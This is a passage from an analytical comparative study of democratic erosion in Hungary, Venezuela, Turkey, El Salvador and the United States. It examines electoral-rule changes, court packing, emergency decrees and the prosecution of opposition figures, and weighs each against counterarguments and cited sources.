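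The higher minimum could address a real problem. Public campaign money attracted parties that existed mainly to collect it, some with names resembling those of genuine parties. Slides by Scheppele, published by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018), include the 2014 ballot, on which eighteen lists appeared and the two largest opposition lists came last. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 8 April 2018* (2018) reports that most candidates did not actively campaign and that people its observers interviewed suspected some of standing only to split the vote. Many of those consulted in 2022 agreed that a higher minimum might reduce the number of fake parties. But the ministry had proposed a minimum of 50 constituencies, and an independent member of parliament got this raised to 71. ODIHR and the Venice Commission recommended a much lower number.

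### Votes from abroad

In 2010 parliament made it easier for ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries to become citizens, and the new electoral law let them vote for party lists even if they had never lived in Hungary. About 550,000 people had gained citizenship by the 2014 election, and nearly 194,000 registered to vote. Fidesz won between 94 and 96 percent of the postal votes in each of the three elections.

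Extending the vote to citizens abroad is common, and the Venice Commission and ODIHR welcome it in principle. But in Hungary, citizens abroad without a Hungarian address could vote by post, while those with one had to travel to an embassy or consulate. The second group included emigrants who had left since 2010, many of whom opposed Orbán. ODIHR found that the election office rejected these emigrants' online registrations if they had typed them without Hungarian accents on a foreign keyboard, but accepted the same mistake from people without a Hungarian address. ODIHR judged the two sets of rules to be at odds with equal suffrage.

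### How many seats each rule was worth

The estimates of seats in this table are Scheppele's, and ODIHR reached the same figure for winner compensation in 2014.

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz's share of the vote | 45% | 49% | 54% |
| Constituencies won | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| Seats out of 199 | 133 (67%) | 133 (67%) | 135 (68%) |
| Seats from winner compensation | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Seats from votes abroad | 1.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

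Fidesz won 133 seats in both 2014 and 2018, the minimum for a two-thirds supermajority. Without winner compensation, it would have had 127 seats in 2014, 128 in 2018 and 129 in 2022.

Scheppele also argues that Fidesz could have moved supporters into close races under a November 2021 law that let people register an address where they did not live. About 157,500 voters registered in 2022 to vote away from their legal residence. The evidence that Fidesz did so is thin. Some 108,000 people had already registered as absentee voters in 2014, and ODIHR found that the number of registered voters per constituency did not rise substantially in 2022. Scheppele writes that nobody can accurately measure the effect, because officials counted these votes together with those of emigrants.

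### What the observers found

ODIHR reported in 2014 that the governing party had an "undue advantage" because of restrictive campaign rules, biased media and campaigning that blurred the line between party and state. Government advertisements were almost identical to Fidesz's. ODIHR (2018) used the same phrase and also cited opaque campaign financing. In 2022 observers assessed the voting positively in the overwhelming majority of polling stations they visited, but again found no level playing field. Fidesz warned that utility bills would rise if the opposition won, and the bills themselves carried messages about how low prices had stayed.

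The bodies responsible for enforcing the rules did little to protect the opposition. A former Fidesz member of parliament headed the State Audit Office from 2010 to 2022. His office found irregularities in the finances of two opposition parties and one alliance after the 2014 election, and in those of four more parties after the 2018 election. Nobody could challenge its conclusions in court. Parliament elected the seven permanent members of the National Election Commission by a two-thirds vote, which Fidesz could supply alone. Parties could add their own members during a campaign, but in 2022 these members joined only about fifty days after the president had called the election.

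The judges still stopped some abuses. On the day of the 2022 election, the government also held a referendum on a law restricting what children could see about homosexuality and gender. Civic groups urged people to spoil their ballots, and the referendum failed because too few people cast valid votes. The Election Commission fined the groups, but the Supreme Court overturned the fines because they violated freedom of expression.

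### Decrees and foundations

The coalition also reduced parliament's role in governing. In 2020 the government declared a "state of danger" because of Covid-19, which let it restrict or suspend certain rights by decree. Decrees needed parliament's approval to last more than fifteen days, but Fidesz controlled parliament. The state of danger was still in force during the 2022 election. One decree gave officials 45 days instead of 15 to answer requests for public information, and another 45 if needed. In March 2022 the prime minister's office used the extension when asked whether a minister's chief of staff still worked there. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread misinformation that hindered the response to the pandemic.

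In 2021 parliament transferred most state universities, with their property, to asset-management foundations. It also gave foundations other public assets, including shares in large companies. The government chose the first trustees, among them ministers and Fidesz politicians. Trustees had no fixed term, and the boards could fill their own vacancies. The government argued that foundations would give universities more flexibility than state ownership. The arrangement was still a form of entrenchment, because a cardinal law governed the foundations.

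### Would Fidesz have won anyway?

Fidesz may have won four elections in a row simply because it was popular. XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014) reports that the Fundamental Rights Center, a conservative think-tank, made this defence after the 2014 election. The Center argued that the new system favours whichever party is more popular and that Fidesz would have won 61 percent of the seats under the old law. The old system did favour the largest party. In 1994 it gave the Socialists 54 percent of the seats for 33 percent of the vote, a bonus as large as the one Fidesz received in 2014.

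The defence is partly right. The single round and the winner's surplus help any party that is well ahead, and in April 2026 they worked against Orbán, as Washington Monthly's *How Viktor Orban Got Rolled by His Own Gerrymander* (2026) describes. But the district map and the unequal rules for voters abroad favoured Fidesz in particular. Scheppele's 2022 conclusion that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely while he controlled the electoral rules proved wrong.

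The opposition's divisions also contributed substantially to its defeats, especially in 2014. Batory (2014), in *With the final votes counted, Fidesz has secured a ‘super-majority’ in Hungary*, gave the opposition some of the blame for its defeat while questioning how fair the election was. According to Scheppele, LMP's refusal to join the centre-left alliance halved the number of constituencies the opposition won, a loss of about ten. Division did so much damage partly because Fidesz had abolished the second round of voting.

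In 2022 six opposition parties united and lost by twenty points. Their joint list received a million fewer votes than the same parties had won separately in 2018, mostly because Jobbik's voters switched to Fidesz. Orbán had paid pensioners an extra month's pension and frozen fuel and food prices, and he presented himself as the candidate who would keep Hungary out of the war in Ukraine. Fidesz received 54 percent of the vote, enough to win under almost any electoral system.

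It is harder to say how many of those votes Fidesz owed to its hold on the media. Scheppele's claim that every broadcaster regularly repeated the government's slogans seems too strong. RTL Klub had more viewers than TV2 and was the only private national channel to offer the parties free airtime. Public television gave Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, five minutes to present his programme, but his alliance also did not use the free advertising slots available to it there. Still, most of the channels ODIHR monitored were biased, and voters outside Budapest had few independent newspapers. The seat estimates exclude any effect of the media, so they probably understate what Fidesz gained from its changes after 2010.

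Even so, the rules don't explain Fidesz's majorities. Without the six seats from winner compensation, the one or two from abroad and a generous estimate of ten from the map, it would still have had about 115 of its 133 seats in 2014, comfortably more than half of parliament. The Center's own figure of 61 percent would have given it about 121. With either number, Orbán would have remained prime minister but without his supermajority.

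## How did Venezuela and Turkey remove their checks?

Unlike Viktor Orbán's coalition in Hungary, neither Hugo Chávez's nor Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's supporters came to power with enough seats to amend the constitution on their own. When Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999, his opponents held most of the seats in Congress. Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won 363 of the 550 seats in Turkey's parliament in 2002, four short of two-thirds. Chávez got around Congress with a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new constitution. Erdoğan relied on referendums and, after a failed coup, on emergency powers.

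### Venezuela's constituent assembly

Few Venezuelans wanted to defend the old political order. The two traditional governing parties took 93 percent of the vote in 1988 and 11 percent in December 1998, according to Brewer-Carías's *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument*. That December Chávez, a former lieutenant-colonel who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency with 56 percent after promising a new constitution.

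Venezuela's 1961 constitution required both houses of Congress to approve amendments and general reforms, and it did not mention a constituent assembly. On 2 February 1999, the day he took office, Chávez decreed a referendum on electing one. The justification was that a sovereign people can replace its constitution when it chooses. Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer who sat in the assembly as an independent and campaigned against its draft, argues that the constitution should have been amended first. He has the better legal argument, though amending it first would have given the discredited parties in Congress a veto. The Supreme Court had allowed such a referendum, and voters approved the assembly in April.

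Voters also approved Chávez's rules for electing the constituent assembly, which dropped proportional representation. Voters chose individual candidates in one national district and one district per state, casting several votes each, and the candidates with the most votes won. Suppose a state has five seats and 100 voters with five votes each. If 60 voters pick the same five government candidates and 40 pick the same five opponents, each government candidate beats each opponent 60 to 40, and the government wins all five seats. Proportional representation would have given it three.

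The real vote was even more lopsided because the opposition was disorganised while the government's supporters coordinated their choices. According to the Carter Center's *Observing Political Change in Venezuela*, Chávez's coalition won 122 of the 131 seats, and opposition parties won six with 38 percent of the vote. Caracas Chronicles' *The Long Journey of the 1999 Constitution* (2019) gives the coalition 125, probably by including the three seats reserved for indigenous communities.

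The assembly curbed rival institutions before it wrote the constitution. In August 1999 it claimed authority over the other branches of government, severely restricted the work of Congress and declared a judicial emergency. An emergency commission removed hundreds of judges in the following months. This had wide support because the judiciary was notoriously corrupt, as Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* explains. In a 1998 United Nations Development Programme survey, 0.8 percent of Venezuelans expressed confidence in the judiciary.

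Voters approved the new constitution on 15 December 1999 by 72 percent to 28, on a turnout of 45 percent. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the Senate. It also added protections by letting voters recall a president and requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature to remove a judge of the new Supreme Tribunal. But before dissolving, the assembly appointed a transitional tribunal, an electoral council, the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller. Critics regarded these appointees as the president's partisans. A year after Chávez's inauguration, every national body that could have checked him had been closed or had new appointees in charge.

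### Packing the Supreme Tribunal

Not all the judges stayed loyal to Chávez. By early 2004 Venezuelan lawyers commonly believed that the tribunal's 20 members were evenly divided between his allies and opponents. In August 2002 a narrow majority had refused to open a criminal case against four generals accused of joining that April's coup, which had briefly removed Chávez. Then the opposition collected 2.7 million signatures for a recall referendum, and the electoral council rejected 876,017 of them, leaving too few. The tribunal's electoral chamber ordered the referendum to go ahead. A week later its constitutional chamber, where Chávez's allies had a majority, overruled it.

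In May 2004 the government's slim majority in the National Assembly passed a new law on the tribunal:

- The tribunal grew from 20 judges to 32, with two more in each of its six chambers.
- A nominee who failed to win two-thirds of the assembly in three votes could win with a simple majority in the fourth.
- A simple majority could "nullify" a judge's appointment, for example because the judge's public attitude harmed the tribunal's prestige.

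The constitution required a two-thirds vote to change a law of this kind, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault*, the coalition passed the change with a simple majority. Supporters said the tribunal needed more judges to handle its workload, but sitting judges told Human Rights Watch that only two or three chambers were struggling. The electoral chamber gained two seats even though it had the fewest cases. Two of its three judges leaned towards the opposition, so the new seats allowed the government to control three of five.

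The government's supporters made a more serious argument that some of their opponents had backed a coup and that judges were protecting them. Human Rights Watch accepts that some in the opposition had subverted the rule of law and that some judges may have let politics influence their rulings, but argues that the remedy was to make the judges more independent.

Within weeks, the three judges behind the most resented rulings had left the tribunal. The assembly nullified the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the generals. He appealed, but the constitutional chamber held that the assembly had only applied the new law. The other two resigned rather than face indefinite suspension. If the tribunal had been split ten to ten, the twelve new seats and three vacancies gave the government about 25 of the 32 seats. The new majority then dismissed hundreds of lower-court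 judges.

Chávez won the August 2004 recall referendum with 59 percent of the vote, so he probably did not need the packed tribunal to survive it, but the government did need the tribunal in 2015.

### Decrees, a licence and term limits

Under the 1999 constitution, three-fifths of the National Assembly can let the president make laws by decree. Chávez received this power in 2000, 2007 and 2010, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2013 and 2015. In September 2010 the governing bloc won only 98 of 165 seats, one short of three-fifths. That December the outgoing assembly, where the bloc still had enough votes, granted Chávez decree power for eighteen months. Maduro was also one vote short in 2013, until the assembly lifted the immunity of a deputy who had broken with the government and her substitute voted in favour.

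RCTV, a private television channel critical of Chávez, went off the open airwaves on 27 May 2007, when its licence expired and the government refused to renew it. A state channel took over its frequency. The government accused RCTV of supporting the 2002 coup, and the channel had kept news of Chávez's return to power off the air. But the government renewed the licence of Venevisión, which expired the same day, after that channel had toned down its criticism. In 2015, with RCTV still off the open airwaves, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the refusal had indirectly restricted free expression.

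Human Rights Watch's *Examen Periódico Universal de Venezuela* (2011) describes a government that first neutralised the courts and then, with no effective judicial control, weakened free expression and civil society. The order mattered because an independent tribunal could have required the government to treat the two channels alike.

In December 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional reforms that would have let the president stand for re-election without limit. Chávez accepted the result, then put the end of term limits to the voters again as a separate amendment, which passed on 15 February 2009. Antonio Ledezma, an opposition candidate, had been elected mayor of greater Caracas in November 2008. In April 2009 the National Assembly created a Capital District under an official appointed by the president and gave it most of the mayor's budget and responsibilities, though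 Ledezma kept his title.

### When an election stopped changing anything

In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Under the constitution, a majority that size could choose a new electoral council. Within about fifteen months, the government and the Supreme Tribunal had deprived the victory of any practical effect.

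| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | The outgoing assembly appointed 13 new judges to the tribunal |
| 30 December 2015 | The electoral chamber suspended the election of the legislators from Amazonas state, three of them from the opposition, over alleged vote-buying |
| January 2016 | The new assembly seated the three, and the tribunal declared it in contempt and its acts void |
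| 2016 | The tribunal struck down an amnesty for political prisoners, upheld an economic emergency that the assembly had rejected and let Maduro adopt the budget without it |
| October 2016 | The electoral council halted a drive for a recall referendum against Maduro |
| 29 March 2017 | The constitutional chamber took over the assembly's legislative powers, but withdrew that part of its ruling days later |

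The tribunal had a legal pretext, since vote-buying can justify repeating an election. But Amazonas had only four of the 167 seats, and a dispute over them could not justify voiding the work of the other 163 legislators. The authorities also never held a repeat election there. Without three of those seats, the opposition had 109 and lost its two-thirds majority.

Maduro then called a constituent assembly in May 2017, but unlike Chávez, he did not first ask voters whether they wanted one. The rules gave small municipalities the same number of seats as far larger ones and reserved about a third of the seats for groups such as workers, students and pensioners. The opposition boycotted the election. Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said that the authorities had overstated turnout by at least a million votes. More than a hundred people died during the protests that spring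 and summer. In August the new assembly took over the legislature's powers, and it dissolved in 2020 without producing a constitution.

Until then the government had mostly accepted vote counts and then reduced the powers of opposition winners. In the presidential election of July 2024 it disregarded the count. The authorities had barred María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition leader, from standing, so Edmundo González ran in her place. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52 percent but never published results by polling station. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, on which González had about two-thirds of the vote. The tribunal endorsed Maduro's victory, and police arrested about two thousand people. González went into exile in Spain, where he still claims to be the legitimate winner, according to Semana's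 *Delcy Rodríguez reveló plan que tiene para 2040 en Venezuela* (2026).

On 3 January 2026 United States forces captured Maduro in Caracas, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. As of 3 December, according to the Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), Rodríguez had promised elections without naming a day, while Machado, who returned in October, wanted a vote in 2027. Washington wanted a new tribunal, then a new electoral council. After that, Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month window for an election.

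All 32 seats on the tribunal are therefore open again. According to the Rio Times' *Venezuela Opposition Wants Lawful Court Vote* (2026), a committee of 11 legislators and 12 civil society representatives screens the candidates, a separate branch of the state that includes the ombudsman and comptroller narrows the list, and the National Assembly makes the final choice. A shortlist is due on 11 December. Chávez's movement still controls the assembly, so the new judges will be independent only if the opposition or Washington can make the movement accept candidates it would not otherwise choose.

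### Turkey's press laws and courts

Erdoğan's majority in 2002 owed a great deal to an electoral rule he had not written. Parties with less than 10 percent of the national vote received no seats, and about 45 percent of votes went to such parties, so the AKP won 66 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. Parliament can amend Turkey's constitution without a referendum if 367 members vote in favor, but an amendment with 330 to 366 votes must go to a referendum. The AKP usually had between 330 and 366 seats, so its largest changes went to the voters.

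Turkey's government put pressure on the press early. According to Bermeo, a revised penal code in 2004 let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. Defamation laws followed, which Erdoğan used widely against critics, and later laws made it easier to block websites and identify internet users. Media ownership probably restricted the press as much as any law, because many outlets belonged to holding companies that depended on government contracts. More than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013, which spread from Istanbul across the country.

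The courts were still a threat to the government. In 2008 six of the eleven Constitutional Court judges voted to ban the AKP for undermining secularism, one short of the seven votes needed, so the party had a reason to reform the court besides wanting more power. Its 2010 package of constitutional amendments, approved by 58 percent of voters in a referendum, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 17, with 14 to be named by the president. Four of the six new seats went immediately to the court's existing substitute judges, so control shifted gradually as other judges retired. Bermeo also lists a clause that moved decisions on banning parties to parliament, but that clause fell three votes short of the 330 it needed in parliament in May 2010 and never reached the voters.

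The 2010 package also enlarged the judges' council, which appoints and disciplines judges, and let judges elect many of its members. The European Commission welcomed the reform as a step in the right direction. Many of the judges and prosecutors who benefited were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States whose movement was then allied with the government. The alliance collapsed, and in December 2013 prosecutors opened a corruption investigation into people close to several ministers.

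Within two months, parliament passed a new law on the council that let the justice minister appoint members directly and control the board that inspects judges. Bermeo counts more than three thousand sitting judges removed within six months. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law in April 2014, but its ruling did not apply retroactively, so officials the minister had already replaced did not get their posts back. Hungary's retired judges had faced a similar situation two years earlier. Another law let the national intelligence agency, whose head the president appoints, collect data from any body in Turkey without a judge's permission.

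### The emergency and the new presidency

In June 2015 the AKP lost its majority in parliament. Coalition talks failed, and Erdoğan called a new election for November, as the constitution allowed. Until then, Turkey had no government with majority support. Fighting with Kurdish militants resumed in late July and changed what the campaign was about. The AKP then won back its majority.

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government, and around 250 people died resisting it. Five days later the government declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years and let it issue decrees with the force of law and seek parliament's approval afterwards. The constitution barred challenges to emergency decrees before the Constitutional Court, but since 1991 the court had checked whether a decree really dealt with the emergency. In October 2016, when two of its members were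 in jail, the court abandoned that check and declared that it could not review emergency decrees at all.

The decrees dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, many by listing their names in an annex, and closed well over a hundred media outlets. The judges' council dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. By comparison, Hungary's retirement rule had covered 274 judges and taken months to apply. The constitution provided for emergency rule, and any government would have pursued the plotters after a bloody coup attempt, but the annexes did not state what each person had done, and the courts had no quick way to find out.

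A decree of September 2016 reached beyond people accused of involvement in the coup, letting the government replace elected mayors accused of links to terrorism with appointed trustees. Within two years, trustees were running about ninety municipalities, mostly in the south-east, that a pro-Kurdish party had won in 2014. This was the first time the government had replaced the winners of Turkish elections on a large scale.

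In April 2017, while the state of emergency was still in force, Turkish voters approved a new constitutional package with 51 percent of the vote. It abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval and call new elections. The president could also issue decrees outside an emergency, although these could not override laws or restrict basic rights. He would choose four of the thirteen members of the judges' council, and his justice minister and the minister's deputy would also sit on it. The Venice Commission had warned before the vote that the package was a dangerous step backwards. On polling day the electoral board accepted ballots without an official stamp, which the opposition said broke the law.

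### Istanbul, 2019 to 2026

On 31 March 2019 Ekrem İmamoğlu, the candidate of the main opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), won the mayoralty of Istanbul by about 14,000 votes. The AKP complained that some polling-station officials were not civil servants, as the law required, and in May the national electoral board annulled his election by seven votes to four. The board let the results for the city council and district mayors stand, although voters had put those ballots in the same envelopes and the same officials had counted them. The board could order a new vote but not choose the winner, so the annulment failed when İmamoğlu won the June re-run by about 800,000 votes and took office.

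İmamoğlu won again in 2024, when the opposition also won many other cities. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled his degree, and a presidential candidate must have one. Police detained him the next day. On 23 March, as his party was choosing him as its presidential candidate, a court jailed him pending trial and the interior ministry suspended him as mayor. Bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026) lists the charges, which include leading a criminal organisation, bribery and bid rigging. He denies them. Prosecutors are seeking a prison sentence of 828 to 2,352 years, and the trial of 436 defendants began in March 2026. He faces a separate trial for "political espionage".

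In 2026 a court also removed the leader of the opposition CHP, Özgür Özel, and reinstated his predecessor, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, on the ground that delegates had taken bribes to elect Özel at the party's 2023 congress. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* (2026) reports that Özel left with 90 members of parliament and founded the New Party, now the main opposition in parliament. On 18 November a criminal court sentenced İmamoğlu and eight others to two years and one month in prison, with a political ban, over the same congress. The sentences take effect only if higher courts uphold them.

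The bribery case may have some basis. *Turkish court once again sentences Imamoğlu to prison over voting fraud* (2026), in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, traces it to complaints by CHP delegates. A former party member alleged payments of $5,000 to $30,000, and prosecutors said that opposition-run municipalities had hired relatives of 24 delegates. But the timing and the targets point to selective enforcement. Arrests of opposition officials multiplied after the opposition's victories in 2024. One of the three defendants the court acquitted, İzmir's mayor Cemil Tugay, had joined Erdoğan's party in October, according to LB.ua's *Суд у Туреччині заборонив головному опоненту Ердогана займатися політикою* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The evidence may still have justified his acquittal.

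İmamoğlu has other convictions. In September 2026 a court gave him the same sentence and another ban for insulting a former district mayor. Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case* notes that courts had twice acquitted him in that case before an appeals court overturned the acquittals on procedural grounds. If any ban becomes final, the city council will elect a new mayor. The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026) suggests that the divided opposition could then lose Istanbul to a member of Erdoğan's coalition without a public vote. The day before the November verdict, the authorities put a trustee in charge of Sözcü, the last major television station sympathetic to the opposition.

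İmamoğlu's remaining legal routes at home narrowed in late November. The Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, made the annulment of his degree final, although his lawyers plan to take the case to the Constitutional Court. On 26 November the Constitutional Court ruled by 14 votes to 1 that his detention had not violated his rights, but it has not yet published its reasons. The president has named twelve of its fifteen judges since 2017, so the vote shows that the opposition can expect little from the court, though not why each judge voted as they did. The European Court of Human Rights has given his application priority. Newsit's *Εκρέμ Ιμάμογλου* (2026) reports that he has since earned a degree from a Brussels university. Even if Turkey recognised it, he would still be in prison, with two trials running and several bans under appeal.

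### How the three sequences compare

| | Hungary | Venezuela | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early majority | 53% of votes, 68% of seats (2010) | About 65% of votes, 93% of assembly seats (1999) | 34% of votes, 66% of seats (2002) |
| Main route | Two-thirds of parliament | Constituent assembly, then referendum | Referendums (2010, 2017), with emergency decrees between them |
| Top court enlarged | 11 to 15 (2011) | 20 to 32 (2004) | 11 to 17 (2010) |
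| Early targets | Constitutional Court and media regulator | Congress and the judges | Press, then the courts |
| Opposition wins that lost their effect | None at national level | Caracas (2009), parliament (2015), presidency (2024) | South-eastern towns (from 2016), Istanbul (2025) |
| Mass arrests or dismissals | No | Yes, above all from 2017 | Yes, from 2016 |

The route affects how much a government can change at once and who can block the change. Venezuela's constituent assembly was the fastest route because it suspended every other institution at once, but it was also the least legal because the 1961 constitution did not provide for one. Turkey's emergency decrees were almost as fast, and neither parliament nor the courts restrained them in practice. Referendums were slower and could fail, as Chávez's did in 2007. In Hungary, Fidesz avoided that risk with its two-thirds majority, so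 it rarely had to break its own rules. Chávez's coalition had only a slim majority in 2004 and ignored a two-thirds requirement to pass the law enlarging the tribunal, which then had no reason to object.

Venezuela fits Haggard and Kaufman's finding that leaders usually weaken courts and other state bodies before they restrict speech and voting. Turkey fits less well, because it restricted speech in its 2004 penal code, six years before the referendum on the courts. But heavy use of such laws came later, so comparing the dates on which laws passed may exaggerate the difference. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024) compare pairs of cases and also find that leaders often go after the media, civil society and the judiciary, with similar tactics across countries.

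Control of the courts better explains when opposition victories lost their effect. Global Americans' *Presidential hegemony and democratic deterioration* summarises a study by Pérez-Liñán, Schmidt and Vairo of 18 Latin American countries between 1925 and 2016, which found that presidents who control both the legislature and the judiciary are a significant source of democratic instability. In Venezuela, the government had lost the legislature by 2015, but control of the tribunal was enough to cancel the loss. In Istanbul in 2019, the electoral board gave in to the government, but the votes were still counted honestly and İmamoğlu took office. By 2025, prosecutors and judges could keep him out of office without tampering with the vote.

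Maduro and Erdoğan moved from legal methods to force at different points. Maduro did so when he could no longer win a fair national vote, first by sending security forces against protesters and then by declaring a result he would not document. Erdoğan carried out mass purges after a real attempt to overthrow him, while he was still winning elections, so electoral weakness cannot explain them. It is a better explanation for the 2025 arrests, which followed the AKP's heavy losses in 2024. Those cases still go through indictments, appeals and reasoned judgments, so İmamoğlu's lawyers have courts to petition. Venezuela's opposition had its tally sheets in 2024, but the only court that could hear the case had already sided with Maduro.

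## Can it happen quickly, and in an old democracy?

Orbán needed almost three years to choose a majority of the judges on Hungary's Constitutional Court, and Chávez needed more than five to bring Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal firmly under his control. In El Salvador, where a civil war had ended only in 1992, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced every constitutional judge on the first day of a new parliament. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but some scholars think its checks have weakened even faster since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The Trump administration and its defenders regard his actions as a lawful use of presidential power.

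### One day in San Salvador

Bukele became president in June 2019, and for his first two years his party, Nuevas Ideas (New Ideas), had no seats in parliament. The Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court judges who review laws, also constrained him, ruling in 2020 that his government could not detain people for breaking the pandemic lockdown unless a law allowed it. In February 2021, Nuevas Ideas won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two-thirds. That majority could elect Supreme Court judges and dismiss them for causes specified by law.

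The new parliament first met on 1 May 2021. That evening it dismissed all five judges without a hearing, accusing them of obstructing the response to the pandemic. It then dismissed the attorney general, whose office was investigating the government's pandemic purchases. The judges ruled the same night that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court building.

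Bukele's party dismissed the sitting constitutional judges at once, whereas Fidesz, with about the same share of seats, had left Hungary's in place. El Salvador's constitution had a procedure for dismissing judges, but the majority skipped its safeguards. Parliament had only one chamber, so no second vote could delay the result. The attorney general runs public prosecutions in El Salvador, and once he was gone, no independent prosecutor could bring a case against anyone involved.

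In September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could stand for a second consecutive term, which the constitution prohibited. TRT Español's *Reforma histórica en El Salvador habilita a Bukele para la reelección indefinida* reports that he won in 2024 with 85 percent of the vote.

### Security and the end of term limits

Bukele owes much of his popularity to the fall in gang violence. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in a weekend, and parliament declared a state of exception, which suspended some constitutional rights and let police arrest people without a warrant. It was still in force more than three years later. By then police had arrested about 88,000 people as gang members or accomplices, according to Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bukele consigue luz verde para su reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025). Human-rights groups say thousands of these arrests were arbitrary and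 about 430 prisoners have died. But violence has fallen to a historic low, and TRT Español notes that voters have been willing to overlook evidence that the government had negotiated with the gangs before the emergency.

The crackdown began ten months after parliament dismissed the judges, so it cannot explain why voters gave Nuevas Ideas its supermajority, though it helps explain why so few of them objected to Bukele's second term. The dismissals probably made the crackdown easier to sustain, since an independent Constitutional Chamber could have limited mass arrests as it had limited the lockdown.

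Until 2025, one parliament had to approve any amendment to El Salvador's constitution, and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds after an election. In January 2025 parliament changed this rule so that a single parliament could do both with the votes of three-quarters of its members. By then it had only 60 seats, and Bukele's party and its allies held 57. On 31 July 2025 those 57 approved an amendment and ratified it the same evening. It abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six, ended the second round of presidential elections and moved the next election from 2029 to 2027.

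Ana Figueroa, who proposed the amendment, argued that the president should be able to stand for re-election without limit because mayors and members of parliament already could. Her argument has some force, because many democracies set no limit on a prime minister's time in office. But parliament can remove a prime minister between elections, while Bukele's party controlled both parliament and the courts. Figueroa also argued that Salvadorans could now decide how long to support their president. Voters had no say on the amendment itself, whereas Venezuelans rejected a similar change in 2007 before accepting it in 2009. In the months before parliament voted on the amendment, dozens of journalists and activists went into exile, and police arrested human-rights defenders, including Ruth López, a lawyer who had reported alleged government corruption.

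Nuevas Ideas confirmed Bukele as its candidate in July 2026 (ABC News, *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term*, 2026). The election is due in February 2027, and *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição* (Salbert, 2026) describes him as the favourite.

### Powers the American president already had

Trump could not have copied Bukele. Amending the United States constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Before the November 2026 elections, his Republican Party held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and led the House of Representatives by only 218 to 212, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026).

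His administration relied instead on powers that presidents already had or claimed to have. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. An executive order directs the federal government without a vote in Congress. Congress passed 49 laws that year, almost all on minor matters.

The administration also took over decisions about spending, which the constitution assigns to Congress. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold funds that Congress has approved, but the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected such funds. One executive order to "reevaluate" foreign aid effectively closed several bodies that Congress had created.

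Trump dismissed the inspectors general (internal auditors who investigate waste and abuse) of at least 17 agencies and the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers. More than 300,000 federal employees were laid off or left voluntarily in 2025, many of them under a temporary cost-cutting office called the Department of Government Efficiency. These departures are weak evidence of aggrandizement, because a president may want a smaller civil service for ordinary reasons. Dismissing the inspectors general is stronger evidence, because their job was to report on the executive.

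Outside the government, the administration put pressure on organisations that depended on it for money or permission:

- **Law firms.** Trump issued executive orders against firms that had represented his political opponents. Four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the constitution, and the government appealed. Several other large firms reached agreements with the White House and promised free legal work.
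- **Universities.** The administration froze research grants. Columbia University agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million to recover its funding, while Harvard sued and won in a federal district court that September.
- **Media.** Paramount, which owned the broadcaster CBS, paid $16 million in July 2025 to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over an interview. It was waiting at the time for the government to approve a merger, though it said the two matters were separate.

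V-Dem's researchers see growing media self-censorship in nearly 40 countries, including the United States, though the United States still scores far higher on freedom of expression than most other countries (Stelter, 2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*).

### What Congress did not do

Congress could have held hearings, refused to confirm appointees or withheld money from the president's priorities, but its Republican majorities rarely did. V-Dem's experts rate from 0 to 4 how readily a legislature investigates and questions the executive. Between 2023 and 2025, the American score fell from 3.7 to 2.3 for investigations and from 3.2 to 1.4 for oversight. Nord and colleagues take these scores to mean that Congress is now unlikely to question illegal or unethical conduct by the executive.

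A president who uses existing powers needs much less support than one who wants new ones. Bukele needed two-thirds of parliament to vote for his changes, while Trump needed only for Congress not to stop him. If both chambers had passed a law to stop him, he could have vetoed it, and 34 senators could have blocked an override, which takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### How far American democracy has fallen

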